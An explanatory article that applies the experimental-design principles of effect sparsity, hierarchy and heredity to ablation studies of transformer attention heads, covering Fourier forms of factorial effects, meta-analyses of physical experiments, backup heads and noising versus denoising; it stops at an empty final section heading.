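# Effect sparsity, hierarchy and heredity among transformer components

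## The three principles, and how ablation turns a network into a factorial experiment

Effect sparsity, effect hierarchy and effect heredity are working principles from the statistics of experimental design. Statisticians use them when an experiment has too many factors, such as temperatures, materials and concentrations, to test every combination. Roughly, few effects matter (sparsity), single factors matter more than combinations (hierarchy), and factors that interact usually also matter on their own (heredity).

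Researchers who study transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, run similar experiments in which they switch off parts of a network and measure how its performance changes. A network has hundreds or thousands of such parts, so nobody can try every combination. A common shortcut is to switch off one part at a time, but this fully shows how the parts affect performance only if something like the three principles holds.

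### Components and ablation

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a long vector of numbers. Each layer adds to that vector through its attention heads and MLP blocks, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. An attention head carries information from one token's position to another's. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. The network turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. A component is any part that a researcher can switch off separately, whether a head, a neuron, an MLP block or a whole layer.

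Ablation means replacing a component's output with something uninformative, most crudely with zero. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a gate, set to 0 or 1, that multiplies the output of each head or MLP block before it enters the residual stream. Setting the gate to 0 removes the component's contribution at every token position without changing the learned parameters. Later components then read an altered stream, so the effect of the ablation includes any resulting changes in their outputs.

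Zero ablation may set a component's output to a value it never produces in normal use. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026), which uses zero ablation, notes that later layers then receive inputs outside their usual range. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on some other input. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) averaged a head's attention pattern rather than its output. The attention pattern is the set of weights that determines which positions the head reads from. In that paper's small models, a uniform pattern gave the same result as the average one, but this may not hold in other models.

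The response is the number a researcher measures after an ablation, such as accuracy or the log-probability of the right answer. Another common choice is the logit difference, which is the score for the right answer minus the score for a specified wrong one. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) used this measure after setting groups of heads to zero.

### Main effects and interactions

In this factorial experiment, each component is a factor with two levels, "intact" and "ablated", and each run of the network under some pattern of gates is one run of the experiment. Industrial experimenters usually judge whether an effect is real by comparing it with the noise between runs. A network with fixed gates and prompts gives nearly the same output every time, so there is almost no noise to compare with. Almost every effect in a network will differ from zero, so "active" has to mean that an effect's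 magnitude exceeds a threshold the experimenter chooses.

For any subset S of k components, let f(S) be the response with the components in S intact and the others ablated. A full factorial experiment measures f for all 2^k subsets.

The averaged main effect of component i is the mean of

f(S with i added) − f(S)

over the 2^(k−1) sets S that do not contain i. The leave-one-out effect, the change when i alone is ablated, has the size of just one of these differences, the one in which every other component is intact, and it can lie far from the average.

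For interactions, the statistician C. F. Jeff Wu (2018), in *A fresh look at effect aliasing and interactions*, starts from conditional main effects: the effect of A while B is at its high level, and the effect of A while B is at its low level. Half the gap between them is the two-way interaction. Without the halving, the same quantity is the second difference,

f(S with i and j) − f(S with i) − f(S with j) + f(S),

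averaged over the 2^(k−2) sets S that contain neither i nor j. It is zero when the two components' contributions simply add up. A three-way interaction measures how far the two-way interaction of A and B changes when C goes from ablated to intact, and so on upward. In practice statisticians compute all of these in one way. They write each factor as a column of plus and minus signs, multiply the columns of the factors involved, and subtract the mean response in the minus rows from the mean response in the plus rows.

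An invented example with two heads, where plus stands for intact:

| Head A | Head B | A × B | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | 4 |
| + | − | − | 2 |
| − | + | − | 1 |
| − | − | + | 1 |

Head A's averaged main effect is 3 − 1 = 2. Head B's is 2.5 − 1.5 = 1, although B has no effect unless A is intact. The second difference is 4 − 2 − 1 + 1 = 2, and the textbook interaction effect is half of that, 1.

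### The same table as a Fourier expansion

Computer scientists often write such a table in another form, as a sum of parity functions:

f(S) = Σ F(T) χ(T, S), summed over all 2^k sets T.

Here χ(T, S) is +1 if S contains an even number of T's members and −1 if it contains an odd number. The weight F(T) is the Fourier coefficient of the set T, and it equals the average of f(S) χ(T, S) over all sets S. Apart from sign, these parity functions are the statisticians' multiplied columns, so each factorial effect is a Fourier coefficient in different units:

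- averaged main effect of i = −2F({i})
- averaged second difference of i and j = 4F({i, j})
- textbook interaction effect of i and j = 2F({i, j})

The first line has a minus sign because an intact component makes the parity odd. For a set T of m components, the averaged m-th difference is (−2)^m F(T), and the textbook effect is 2(−1)^m F(T). In the example above, the coefficients are F(∅) = 2 (the mean response), F({A}) = −1, F({B}) = −0.5 and F({A, B}) = 0.5.

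In the Fourier form, the variance of the response over all 2^k settings equals the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding F(∅). In the example, that sum is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, so head A's main effect accounts for two thirds of the variance, and head B's main effect and the interaction account for one sixth each.

The relative size of effects of different orders depends on the scale used to measure them. In the example, the interaction is as large as A's main effect when measured as a second difference, but half as large when measured as a textbook effect. This gap doubles with each further order, so a claim that interactions in a network are "small" or "large" means little until the scale is known.

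### Sparsity, hierarchy and heredity

**Effect sparsity** is the principle that a small share of the 2^k − 1 possible effects accounts for most of the variation in the response. The name comes from the statisticians George Box and R. Daniel Meyer, who used it in *Analyzing Two-Level Fractional Factorial Experiments for Possible Dispersion Effects* (1984), though later writers usually cite a paper of theirs from 1986. In *Some New Ideas in the Analysis of Screening Designs* (1985), they postulated that a small proportion of effects is "active" and the rest are "inert".

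Box and Meyer also describe factor sparsity, in which all the active effects, including interactions, involve the same few factors. Their example is a Japanese welding experiment with nine factors and 16 runs. Only two factors, the drying period and the material welded, seemed to affect the weld's strength, so Box and Meyer could treat the 16 runs as four repeats of a complete two-factor experiment. Factor sparsity is a stronger claim than effect sparsity. If only d of the k factors are involved, at most 2^d − 1 of the 2^k − 1 possible effects can be active, which is a small share when d is well below k. But effect sparsity does not imply factor sparsity, because a network could have a handful of large effects scattered over dozens of heads.

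The term "active" is looser than it sounds. JMP's *Fundamental principles of factorial effects in designed experiments*, a guide from a statistical software maker, notes that with enough runs many or even most effects reach statistical significance, and it treats sparsity as finding the largest ones. Only this reading makes sense for a network, where noise doesn't set a minimum size for a detectable effect.

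**Effect hierarchy** is the principle that main effects tend to be larger than two-way interactions, and two-way interactions larger than three-way ones. Wu and Michael Hamada gave it its standard form in their textbook *Experiments* (2000). The JMP guide adds that effects of the same order are equally likely to be important. The principle has known exceptions. *Guiding Principles in the Search for Interactions* gives one from ecology, where interactions among several species at once affect the diversity of an ecosystem.

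**Effect heredity** is the principle that an interaction is active only if its parent effects are. The parents of the interaction AB are A and B. Hamada and Wu introduced the idea in 1992 in *Analysis of designed experiments with complex aliasing*. The distinction between strong and weak heredity goes back to Chipman's *Bayesian Variable Selection with Related Predictors* (1994, published in a journal in 1996). Chipman gave AB a separate probability of being active in each of four cases, where neither parent is active, only A is, only B is, or both are. Strong heredity sets the first three probabilities to zero, so both parents must be active, while weak heredity sets only the first to zero, so one active parent is enough.

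Under strong heredity, a model with the three-way interaction ABC must also contain A, B, C, AB, AC and BC (JMP, *Effect Heredity*, 2026). Weak heredity requires only an unbroken chain of these terms, such as B and BC.

Heredity rules out most possible models. Ten factors have 10 main effects and 45 two-way interactions, and a model is a choice of which of these 55 effects are active, so there are 2^55 possible models. By Chipman's counting formulas, about 0.1 percent of them satisfy strong heredity and about 5 percent satisfy weak heredity.

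Chipman also gave reasons not to treat heredity as a law. Suppose Y = A·exp(BC), a form that occurs in atmospheric science. Taking logarithms gives log Y = log A + BC, which has an interaction between B and C but no main effect of either. The effects are different on the original scale. Moving from probabilities to logits could similarly change which effects appear in a network.

He also warns that weak heredity can hold for one coding of the factors and fail for another, depending on where the zero of each factor is set. Shifting A and B by a constant changes which lower-order terms appear when the product AB is expanded. For ablation, the corresponding choice is whether to measure a component's own effect from the intact network or as an average over all settings, and this choice determines whether backup components satisfy heredity.

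### Aliasing: why analysts need the principles

A full factorial experiment can show whether the principles hold for a given system. Running every combination isn't always feasible, though, and an analyst who has run only a fraction of them uses the principles as assumptions.

The smallest useful case has three factors, heads A, B and C, and four runs instead of eight. The four runs are those in which the product of the three signs is positive. Statisticians write this rule as I = ABC.

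| Run | A | B | C | B × C | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all intact | + | + | + | + | 3 |
| only A intact | + | − | − | + | 3 |
| only B intact | − | + | − | − | 1 |
| only C intact | − | − | + | − | 1 |

The columns for A and B × C are identical, so any estimate of the main effect of A is an estimate of that effect plus the BC interaction. Effects that cannot be separated using these four runs are called aliases. Likewise, B is an alias of AC, and C is an alias of AB. The ABC interaction cannot be separated from the overall mean.

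The invented responses in the table fit two different networks. In one, only head A affects the response. In the other, head A has no effect, and the response is high whenever B and C are both intact or both ablated. In either case, the contrast for A is 2 and the contrasts for B and C are 0.

Nearly every analyst would choose the first network, and all three principles support that choice. Hierarchy favours a main effect over an interaction. Heredity counts against BC because neither B nor C shows an effect of its own. Sparsity justifies reading the two zeros as absent effects, although a main effect of B could in principle have cancelled an equal and opposite AC interaction. None of these reasons comes from the data. The course notes *Fractional factorial designs* give the general rule that an effect is estimable only if we assume all its aliases are zero.

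Good assumptions can help identify interactions even in a small experiment. Wu recounts a fatigue experiment on metal castings with seven factors and 12 runs. Each main effect was partly mixed with every two-way interaction that did not involve it, and the original analysts considered only main effects. They picked out factors F and D, but the sign of D puzzled them. Hamada and Wu searched again, allowing interactions and using heredity to prune the candidates, and chose F and the interaction FG. The share of variation explained rose from 0.45 with F alone to 0.9. Their model satisfies weak heredity but not strong heredity, because it includes the main effect of F but not that of G.

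### What the principles would save in a transformer

Ablation studies also test only a fraction of the possible settings, usually a tiny one. *Marginals Before Conditionals* examined a small transformer with 16 heads, which can be switched on and off in 65,536 combinations. At each of three stages of training, it zeroed one head at a time, which covers 17 of those combinations, counting the intact network. Late in training, removing any one of the four heads in the first layer raised the loss by 3.1 to 3.7 nats (the natural unit of log-probability). Those effects are very large, but they don't show whether removing two of the heads would raise the loss by about 7 nats or by hardly more than removing one.

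Ablating many heads at once does not separate their individual effects from their interactions. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* compared ablating single heads with ablating the attention patterns of all heads at once. In models with two or more of the heads under study, ablating all the patterns tended to have the stronger effect. Interactions could produce this result, but simply adding the heads' separate effects would too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* removed increasingly large groups of heads, up to half the network, in an order fixed by a prior ranking. This follows only one path through the table of settings, and the response at each step mixes main effects with interactions of every order.

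Measuring interactions directly means ablating pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers use as a standard test case, has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 144 heads and 10,296 pairs. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 1,024 heads and 523,776 pairs. One machine can handle the GPT-2 small pairs, but the Llama pairs take a lot of compute because each one needs its own pass over a whole set of prompts. Triples take even more, since there are 487,344 in GPT-2 small and about 178 million in the Llama model.

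Heredity would reduce the number of pairs to test. Suppose single ablations show that 20 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matter. Under strong heredity, only pairs among those 20 can interact, which leaves 190 to test. Under weak heredity, at least one head in the pair must be among the 20, which leaves 2,670. If 50 heads in Llama-3.1-8B matter singly, strong heredity leaves 1,225 pairs and weak heredity leaves 49,925.

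Some search methods already exploit this kind of structure. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) reports that interactions among the input features of language models are often hierarchical, meaning that a higher-order interaction comes with its lower-order subsets. The method built on this regularity needed a tenth as many model runs as its predecessor, and Butler also applied it to attention heads.

Testing only pairs with an active member saves ablations, but it can miss interactions if heredity fails. For example, two heads that can each perform the other's function may both appear inactive when a researcher ablates them one at a time, so the search would never ablate them together.

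## What 113 published data sets showed about the three principles

For a long time, the evidence for the three principles came mainly from experimenters' experience. In 2006, Xiang Li, Nandan Sudarsanam and Daniel Frey quantified the principles in a journal article, *Regularities in Data from Factorial Experiments*. JMP cites the article as evidence that the principles are reasonable assumptions, but grants that anyone who has run enough experiments will have seen exceptions. Li's 2006 MIT doctoral dissertation, *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application*, describes the same analysis at length.

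Li collected 46 two-level full factorial experiments from journals and textbooks, in fields such as chemistry, materials, manufacturing and mechanical engineering. Many experimenters had measured several responses in the same runs, so the 46 experiments gave 113 data sets. Of these, 105 came from experiments with three or four factors, and the largest experiment had seven. Li left out fractional experiments because analysing them means assuming the principles he wanted to test.

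### Deciding which effects are active

Most of these experimenters ran each combination once, which leaves no repeated runs from which to estimate the noise. Li therefore used a method by the statistician Russell Lenth, which estimates the noise from the effects themselves:

1. Take the median size of all the effects, ignoring signs, and multiply it by 1.5. If the effects were pure noise with a normal distribution, this would give roughly their standard deviation.
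2. Drop every effect larger than 2.5 times that number, and repeat the calculation on the rest. The result is the pseudo standard error.
3. Multiply it by a value from the t-distribution, which depends on the number of effects. Any effect larger than the product is active.

One of Li's examples is a five-factor experiment on recycling laser-printed paper, with brightness as the response. It has 31 effects. The pseudo standard error is about 1.56, and only the main effect of adding sodium sulfite exceeds the threshold of about 3.45.

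A researcher could use the same method to set the threshold for a full table of ablations. But the method assumes sparsity, because it treats the median effect as noise, which makes sense only if most effects are inert. If all the effects in a system were large and about equal, the threshold would exceed them all, and the method would classify none as active. Li's overall rates are therefore weak evidence for sparsity. Comparisons between main effects and interactions are safer, because the same threshold applies to both within each data set.

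### Activity rates and sizes

| | Main effects | Two-way interactions | Three-way interactions | Four-way interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible effects | 410 | 569 | 383 | 141 |
| Active effects | 170 | 63 | 26 | 4 |
| Share active | 41% | 11% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| 95% confidence interval | 37–46% | 9–14% | 4.5–9.8% | 0.8–7.1% |

Two in five main effects were active, too many to call them sparse. Interactions were sparse, and the share that were active fell with each higher order. Across the four columns, 263 of 1,503 effects were active, or about 17 percent.

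After rescaling every response to run from 0 to 100, Li found that the median main effect was about four times the median two-way interaction, which in turn was more than twice the median three-way interaction. Many interactions were still larger than the median main effect. These ratios are for effects as textbooks define them. If one instead measures interactions as second and third differences, the median main effect is only about twice the median two-way interaction, which is only somewhat larger than the median three-way interaction.

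Hierarchy describes the typical size of effects at each order, but there are far more possible effects at high orders. With 12 factors there are 66 possible two-way interactions and 220 three-way ones, so Li's rates would give about 7 active two-way interactions and 15 active three-way ones. Applied to the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the same rates would give about 1,100 active pairs and 33,000 active triples. The rates come from experiments with three to seven factors, so these counts are not predictions, but they show that a network could follow hierarchy on average while high-order interactions still produce much of its behaviour.

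### How strongly heredity held

Li measured heredity by computing how often a two-way interaction was active given how many of its parent main effects were active. The rate was 33 percent when both parents were active, 4.5 percent when one was, and 0.48 percent when neither was. The pattern was weaker for three-way interactions, which were active 15 percent of the time with three active main effects, 6.7 percent with two, 3.5 percent with one, and 1.2 percent with none.

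These rates imply that about 53 of the 63 active two-way interactions had two active parents, nine had one, and one had none. Testing only the pairs with two active parents would have covered about 28 percent of all pairs and found 84 percent of the active interactions.

However, pooling the data sets probably makes heredity look stronger than it is within a typical experiment. Hardly any main effects or interactions are active in a noisy experiment, while many of both are active in a precise one. Combining the two kinds of experiment creates a correlation between active interactions and active main effects, even if they are unrelated within each experiment.

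The largest experiment in the collection is a study by an engineer named Lloyd of drag in a disengaged wet clutch, which should pass no torque but in practice passes some. Lloyd varied seven factors, and 21 of the 127 effects were active, including five main effects and nine two-way interactions. Four of the ten pairs with two active parents interacted, compared with five of the ten pairs with only one. Weak heredity held without exception, but interactions were no more likely with two active parents than with one.

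All five of those one-parent interactions involved the grooving of the friction material. Grooving had a main effect close to zero because it raised the drag at one rotation speed and lowered it by nearly as much at the other. An engineer who changed only the grooving at one speed could easily have seen a sizeable effect. Li's main effects are averages over all settings of the other factors, so his heredity rates don't directly apply to studies that ablate one component at a time from an intact network.

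### The direction of interactions

Li also reported a fourth regularity, which he called asymmetric synergistic interaction structure. It concerns the sign of an interaction. For each factor, call the level that raises the response on average its high level. Li's definition then amounts to this: an interaction is synergistic if the response with both factors high exceeds what the two main effects predict, and anti-synergistic if it falls short. In symbols, a synergistic interaction satisfies

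β₁ β₂ β₁₂ > 0,

where β₁ and β₂ are the main effects and β₁₂ is the interaction.

Of all 569 two-way interactions, 64 percent were synergistic. Of the 63 active ones, 52 (83 percent) were. The name includes "asymmetric" because a synergistic interaction also raises the response when both factors are low. An engineer who wants a larger response therefore gets a larger increase than the main effects alone would give, while one who wants a smaller response gets a smaller reduction.

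Backup components in a network would produce the opposite sign. If two heads both raise the log-probability of the right answer and each can replace the other, having both adds less than their main effects predict. Under Li's definition, this redundancy is anti-synergistic, the minority type among physical experiments, with 11 active cases out of 63. But the label depends on the direction of the response. Loss is negative log-probability, and negating the response flips the sign of all three terms in the product, so the same redundant pair counts as synergistic when a researcher measures loss.

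The regularity also depends on the scale of the response. Suppose two factors each double the response, so that the four settings give 1, 2, 2 and 4. The second difference is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, a synergistic interaction. In base-2 logarithms, the responses are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the interaction is zero. Li tested this on the 107 data sets with only positive values. After a log transformation, the synergistic share fell to 50 percent of all two-way interactions and 57 percent of the active ones. Neither share differs reliably from an even split.

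Effects that multiply can't be the whole explanation, though, because the logarithm would then also have removed most of the interactions. Taking the logarithm reduced the number of active effects in 13 data sets, increased it in 28 and left it unchanged in 66. In the clutch experiment, the number of active two-way interactions rose from nine to twelve. Li left the cause of the regularity open. Reporting log-probabilities instead of probabilities applies the same transformation, and these results give no reason to expect it to generally reduce the number of interactions in a network.

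### A later count

A second group, Weese, Ockuly and colleagues, counted effects in response-surface experiments, which use three or more levels per factor so that the analyst can fit curves and look for an optimum. They presented the work in a talk, *A Meta Analysis of Response Surface Designs*, and published it as a journal article in 2017. They drew a random sample from 24,286 search results for papers from 1990 to 2014 and analysed 263 responses from 134 papers. By the usual 5 percent significance test, 58 percent of main effects and 21 percent of two-way interactions were active. Correcting for the large number of tests lowered these figures to 52 and 16 percent.

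Both rates are higher than Li's, but they aren't directly comparable because the two groups used different tests and different kinds of experiment. The median main effect, measured by t-statistics, was about 3.7 times the median interaction, which agrees well with Li's factor of about four.

The groups differ more on heredity. The table divides the active two-way interactions by how many of their parents are active. Li's column is calculated from his rates, and the other column uses the uncorrected test.

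| Active parents | Li | Weese and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 84% | 65% |
| One | 14% | 30% |
| Neither | 2% | 5% |

In both collections, interactions with no active parent are rare. But a search that relied on strong heredity would have missed about one active interaction in six in Li's data and one in three in the later sample. Weak heredity is the safer assumption for physical experiments, but it leaves many more pairs to test.

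Weese and colleagues could also measure quadratic effects, which describe how a response curves as one factor changes. About 27 percent of the active ones belonged to factors with no active main effect. This can easily happen near an optimum, where the response falls off on both sides and the overall slope is close to zero. Their talk can't be used to check Li's findings on the signs of interactions, because they sorted the interactions by a different rule.

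### Why the principles hold in physical experiments

Mathematics does not require a system to follow the principles. JMP bases heredity on observational evidence, and Li attributes much of the regularity to the people who design the experiments.

In his view, sparsity reflects what experimenters know more than how systems behave. Measuring each additional effect takes more runs, so an engineer who knew the important factors in advance would test only those. Because engineers have to guess, some of the effects they test turn out to be inert.

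Hierarchy comes partly from the narrow ranges that engineers explore. Any smooth response is nearly linear over a small enough region. If each factor varies by h either side of its starting point, main effects shrink roughly in proportion to h, two-way interactions to h², and three-way interactions to h³. Halving the range therefore cuts main effects to about half and two-way interactions to about a quarter. Many experiments aim to refine a product that already works, and their ranges are narrow enough for this to matter.

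Engineers also choose variables that keep the description simple. In Li's example, the lift and drag of an aeroplane wing depend on its span and its chord (the width from front to back), but engineers describe lift and drag using the wing's area (span times chord) and aspect ratio (span divided by chord). This builds part of the interaction between span and chord into the variables before anyone runs an experiment.

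The published record is also selective. Experimenters often run a cheap screening experiment first, then run the full factorial only on the factors that pass, which would inflate all of Li's activity rates. In the later sample, 48 of the 134 papers mentioned such a step. Weese and colleagues also warn of unpublished results, and their sample was limited to papers that printed all their data.

### Which of these conditions ablation lacks

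A transformer differs from a clutch or a paper mill on most of these points, but not every difference counts against the principles. Sparsity, for example, may hold more strongly in a transformer than in the physical experiments. Interpretability researchers usually ablate every head in a model, including those with no part in the task, whereas an engineer starts from a short list of plausible factors. If heads specialise at all, the share of active main effects on a given task should be well below Li's 41 percent.

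The argument for hierarchy from narrow ranges fails here because ablation usually removes a component's whole contribution, and the response may not be close to linear over such a large change. Researchers also can't redefine the factors as freely as an aeronautical engineer can, because the architecture fixes what counts as a head or a layer. They can still choose which response to measure, and therefore the scale on which interactions appear.

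Training removes another safeguard, because it changes all of a transformer's components together, each in response to what the others already contribute. The flatness of a clutch's spacer plate, by contrast, does not adjust to the viscosity of the oil. The training loss also measures only the output of the whole network, so a useful head need not have a large effect of its own. As a result, training can produce pairs of heads that can replace each other, which a search guided by heredity would miss.

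The levels also differ, because a clutch might plausibly run at either level of a factor in Lloyd's experiment, while a network normally runs with everything intact. It is also trained intact, except with methods such as dropout, which switch off random parts during training. Averaging a head's effect over all settings, as Li did for his factors, means averaging mostly over networks with about half their heads missing, or around 72 heads in GPT-2 small. The output of such a network may have little to do with the behaviour the researcher wants to explain.

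## Two interchangeable heads: how the definition of a main effect decides the verdict

Suppose a model succeeds at a task if at least one of two attention heads, A and B, is intact. If success is 1 and failure is 0, the response is 1 with both heads intact, 1 with only A, 1 with only B, and 0 with neither.

Ablating either A or B alone changes nothing because the other head still does the job, so both leave-one-out effects are 0. The second difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, a large interaction between two heads that have no main effects. By this measure, even weak heredity fails.

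Using averaged main effects reverses the verdict. Head A adds 0 when B is intact and 1 when B is ablated, so its averaged main effect is 1/2, and so is B's. The textbook interaction, which is half the second difference, is −1/2. Both parents of the interaction are active, so strong heredity holds.

A researcher could also start with both heads ablated and restore one at a time. Restoring either head raises the response from 0 to 1, so each head has a main effect of 1, and strong heredity holds again.

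All of these verdicts use the same four responses, so no further experiment can settle which one is right. For any pair of heads,

effect of A with B intact = averaged main effect of A + half the second difference

effect of A with B ablated = averaged main effect of A − half the second difference.

Redundancy makes the second difference negative, so the leave-one-out effect falls below the average. Here the two terms cancel exactly. *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD* (MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris) gives an everyday example, in which a classifier decides whether a sentence is in French. Swapping one word for an English one barely changes the answer, even though the words are the classifier's only evidence.

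### Partial backups and exclusive-or

Researchers have found backup heads in real models, but these usually replace only part of what is lost. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites a measurement in which the compensation was about 0.7 of the original contribution.

Suppose head A contributes 1, and head B contributes 0.6 but only when A is ablated. The response is then 1 with both heads, 1 with only A, 0.6 with only B, and 0 with neither. The leave-one-out effects are 0.4 for A and 0 for B, and the second difference is −0.6. Weak heredity holds because A is active, but strong heredity fails because B is not. If we instead average each head's effect over the presence and absence of the other, the main effects are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and the textbook interaction is −0.3, half the second difference. Strong heredity now holds because both main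 effects are nonzero.

If the backup head, B, restores a share r of what is lost when A is ablated, its averaged main effect is r/2, the same size as the textbook interaction. This main effect comes entirely from the settings in which A is ablated, so it measures what B can do, even though B may do nothing in the intact network.

Averaging can also make heredity fail. Suppose the response is 1 when exactly one head is intact and 0 otherwise (exclusive-or). Ablating either head in the intact network raises the response from 0 to 1, so both leave-one-out effects are active and heredity holds. But head A raises the response by 1 when head B is ablated and lowers it by 1 when B is intact, so its averaged main effect is 0. The same is true of B. The textbook interaction is −1, so the averaged effects violate heredity. The grooving in Lloyd's clutch experiment came close to this pattern, with opposite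 effects at the two rotation speeds.

The table lists these cases and one in which the model needs both heads. Each effect is the response with the head intact minus the response with it ablated.

| Case | Effects from the intact model (A, B) | Averaged main effects (A, B) | Effects from the fully ablated model (A, B) | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | −1 |
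| B partly backs up A | 0.4, 0 | 0.7, 0.3 | 1, 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Both heads needed | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | −2 |

### Larger groups of interchangeable heads

With k interchangeable heads, the task fails only when all k are ablated. Every Fourier coefficient then follows from that one failure. For a non-empty set T, the parity is +1 in half the settings and −1 in the other half, so F(T) would be 0 if the response were always 1. The single failure removes a +1 from the 2^k terms being averaged, so

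F(T) = −1/2^k for every non-empty T.

All 2^k − 1 textbook effects therefore have the same size, 1/2^(k−1). Three heads have three main effects, three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction, each of size 1/4. Inside the group, sparsity fails because no small subset of effects dominates, and hierarchy fails because high-order effects are as large as main effects. Strong heredity holds because every effect is active. The main effects account for k/(2^k − 1) of the variance, or 43 percent for three heads and about 1 percent for ten.

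"Active" here means active relative to the other effects in the group. With ten heads, each effect is only about 0.002, so a fixed threshold could easily exclude them all, and Lenth's method would exclude them too.

When effects are measured from the intact network, ablating any incomplete subset of the same group changes nothing, so every effect is zero except the k-way interaction, which has size 1. The effects are as sparse as they can be, but they completely violate hierarchy and heredity. MacLeod and colleagues suggest a quick check for such cases: ablating a set of heads together and comparing the change with the sum of the changes from ablating each head separately. For this group, the joint change has size 1 and the sum is 0. A match would be less conclusive, since interactions of opposite sign can cancel.

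### The ablation rate

A full factorial experiment ablates each component in half its runs. An experimenter who samples settings at random can choose another rate, p. Let a be 1 when head A is ablated and 0 when it is intact, and define b in the same way for head B. The response of the two interchangeable heads is then 1 − ab. If the experimenter ablates the heads independently, the variance divides as follows:

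1. Both heads are ablated with probability p², so the total variance of the response is p²(1 − p²).
2. Averaging over B leaves 1 − pa. Its variance, p³(1 − p), is the part due to A's main effect.
3. B's main effect contributes the same amount, so the two together contribute 2p³(1 − p).
4. Dividing by the total gives a main-effect share of 2p/(1 + p).

The main effects' share is 67 percent at p = 0.5 and 9.5 percent at p = 0.05. An experimenter using p = 0.5 would therefore report mostly main effects, while one using p = 0.05 would report mostly interaction, even though the heads are the same.

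Step 2 also shows that the averaged effect of A is p. It approaches the leave-one-out effect as p approaches 0 and the effect from the fully ablated model as p approaches 1, and it equals the factorial average at p = 0.5.

A low ablation rate keeps the network closer to normal use. At 5 percent, an experimenter ablates about seven of GPT-2 small's 144 heads per run, compared with 72 at 50 percent. But at the lower rate, any given pair is ablated together in only one run in 400, rather than one in four, so finding redundancy takes many more runs.

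### Noising and denoising

Interpretability researchers already make measurements from both ends of the table. In activation patching, they run a model on a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour of interest, and on a similar corrupted prompt, which does not. They then copy a component's output from one run into the other. Noising, like the resample ablation described earlier, copies corrupted values into the clean run and tests whether the clean values are necessary for the behaviour. Denoising copies clean values into the corrupted run and tests whether they are sufficient to restore it.

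Heimersheim and Nanda stress that noising and denoising are not symmetric. If a later component needs both A and B, noising either one has an effect, but denoising either one alone has none, because the other still carries its corrupted value. If either A or B is enough, denoising either one has an effect, but noising either one alone has none.

But the match with the two-head table is not exact, because a corrupted prompt differs from the clean one only in some respects. With one prompt about Angela Merkel and another about Joe Biden, patching finds the components that distinguish the two leaders, but not those that detect that the answer should be a country. The latter work normally in both runs, so the corrupted run is far from a fully ablated network.

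Patched values also carry the effects of earlier components. In a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an early head passes on the word "Nobel", and a later neuron combines it with "Peace". The circuit needs both components, but denoising the neuron alone restores the answer because the neuron's clean value already reflects the head's output.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as imperfect versions of the either-or case. If a backup head contributes only when the primary head is missing, its output in the clean run contains little of the answer, because the primary head is present in that run. Copying that output into the corrupted run would do little, so denoising would miss the backup, as noising does. To reveal it, a researcher has to ablate the primary head and let the backup recompute its output.

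*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this approach, looking for heads whose effects grow after the primary heads are removed. Its score for ranking known backups above other heads was about 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.40 when other sets of heads that did similar damage were removed instead. The backups' effects therefore grow in response to the loss of particular heads, not to general damage to the network.

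### Sorting connections into AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the difference between noising and denoising to classify interactions. They study edges, the connections along which one component feeds another, and group the edges that enter the same component. In an AND gate the receiving component needs all its inputs, in an OR gate any one is enough, and in an ADDER gate the contributions add up. Chen and colleagues search for the important edges twice and label each edge by which search finds it:

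- noising only: AND
- denoising only: OR
- both: ADDER.

Chen and colleagues first tested the idea on one-layer transformers with two heads. In the OR version, the response is 1 when either or both heads are present and 0 when neither is. In the ADDER version, the first head alone gives 1, the second alone gives 1.5, both together give 2.5 and neither gives 0. When they searched the OR version by noising, a method that estimates every effect from the intact network found neither head. ACDC, which tests edges in turn and permanently removes those that seem unimportant, found one of the two. Once it had removed one head, the other became essential, so which head it found depended on the order of the search.

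Chen and colleagues then applied the method to GPT-2 small, mainly on a task where the correct completion of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". They removed one or two edges entering the same component and measured how far the model's output distribution moved. Removing two AND edges moved it about as much as removing one, while removing two ADDER edges moved it much more than removing one. Both results fit the labels. Removing a single OR edge had little effect, but this is weak support for the OR label because the noising search had already selected these edges for having little effect on their own.

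The OR edges entering a component nearly always came from heads with the same function, while the AND edges came from heads with different functions. This agrees with the idea that OR gates capture interchangeable parts.

The labels depend on the threshold each search uses to separate important edges from unimportant ones, though. Chen and colleagues assume that the two searches should return equal numbers of edges. When the denoising search returned far fewer edges than the other, many ADDER edges were labelled AND, and when it returned far more, many were labelled OR.

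In the two-head cases, the label can also depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, both heads in the partial-backup pair would count as OR. At 0.3, the primary head would pass both tests and count as ADDER, while its backup would still count as OR. Exclusive-or heads would count as ADDER at either threshold because each has a large effect from both ends, even though the two effects have opposite signs and average to zero.

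This limits what we can infer about hierarchy from the counts. ADDER gates contributed most to the output in these experiments, as hierarchy would predict. But a strong edge with a partial backup can pass both tests and be classified as ADDER, which makes additive effects look more important than they are. The proportions also vary by search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of all three types, while the other two methods found far fewer OR edges.

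*CLUE* (2025) later used the same scheme to make models unlearn information, and *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) used it to study models during post-training.

### How the response creates or removes interactions

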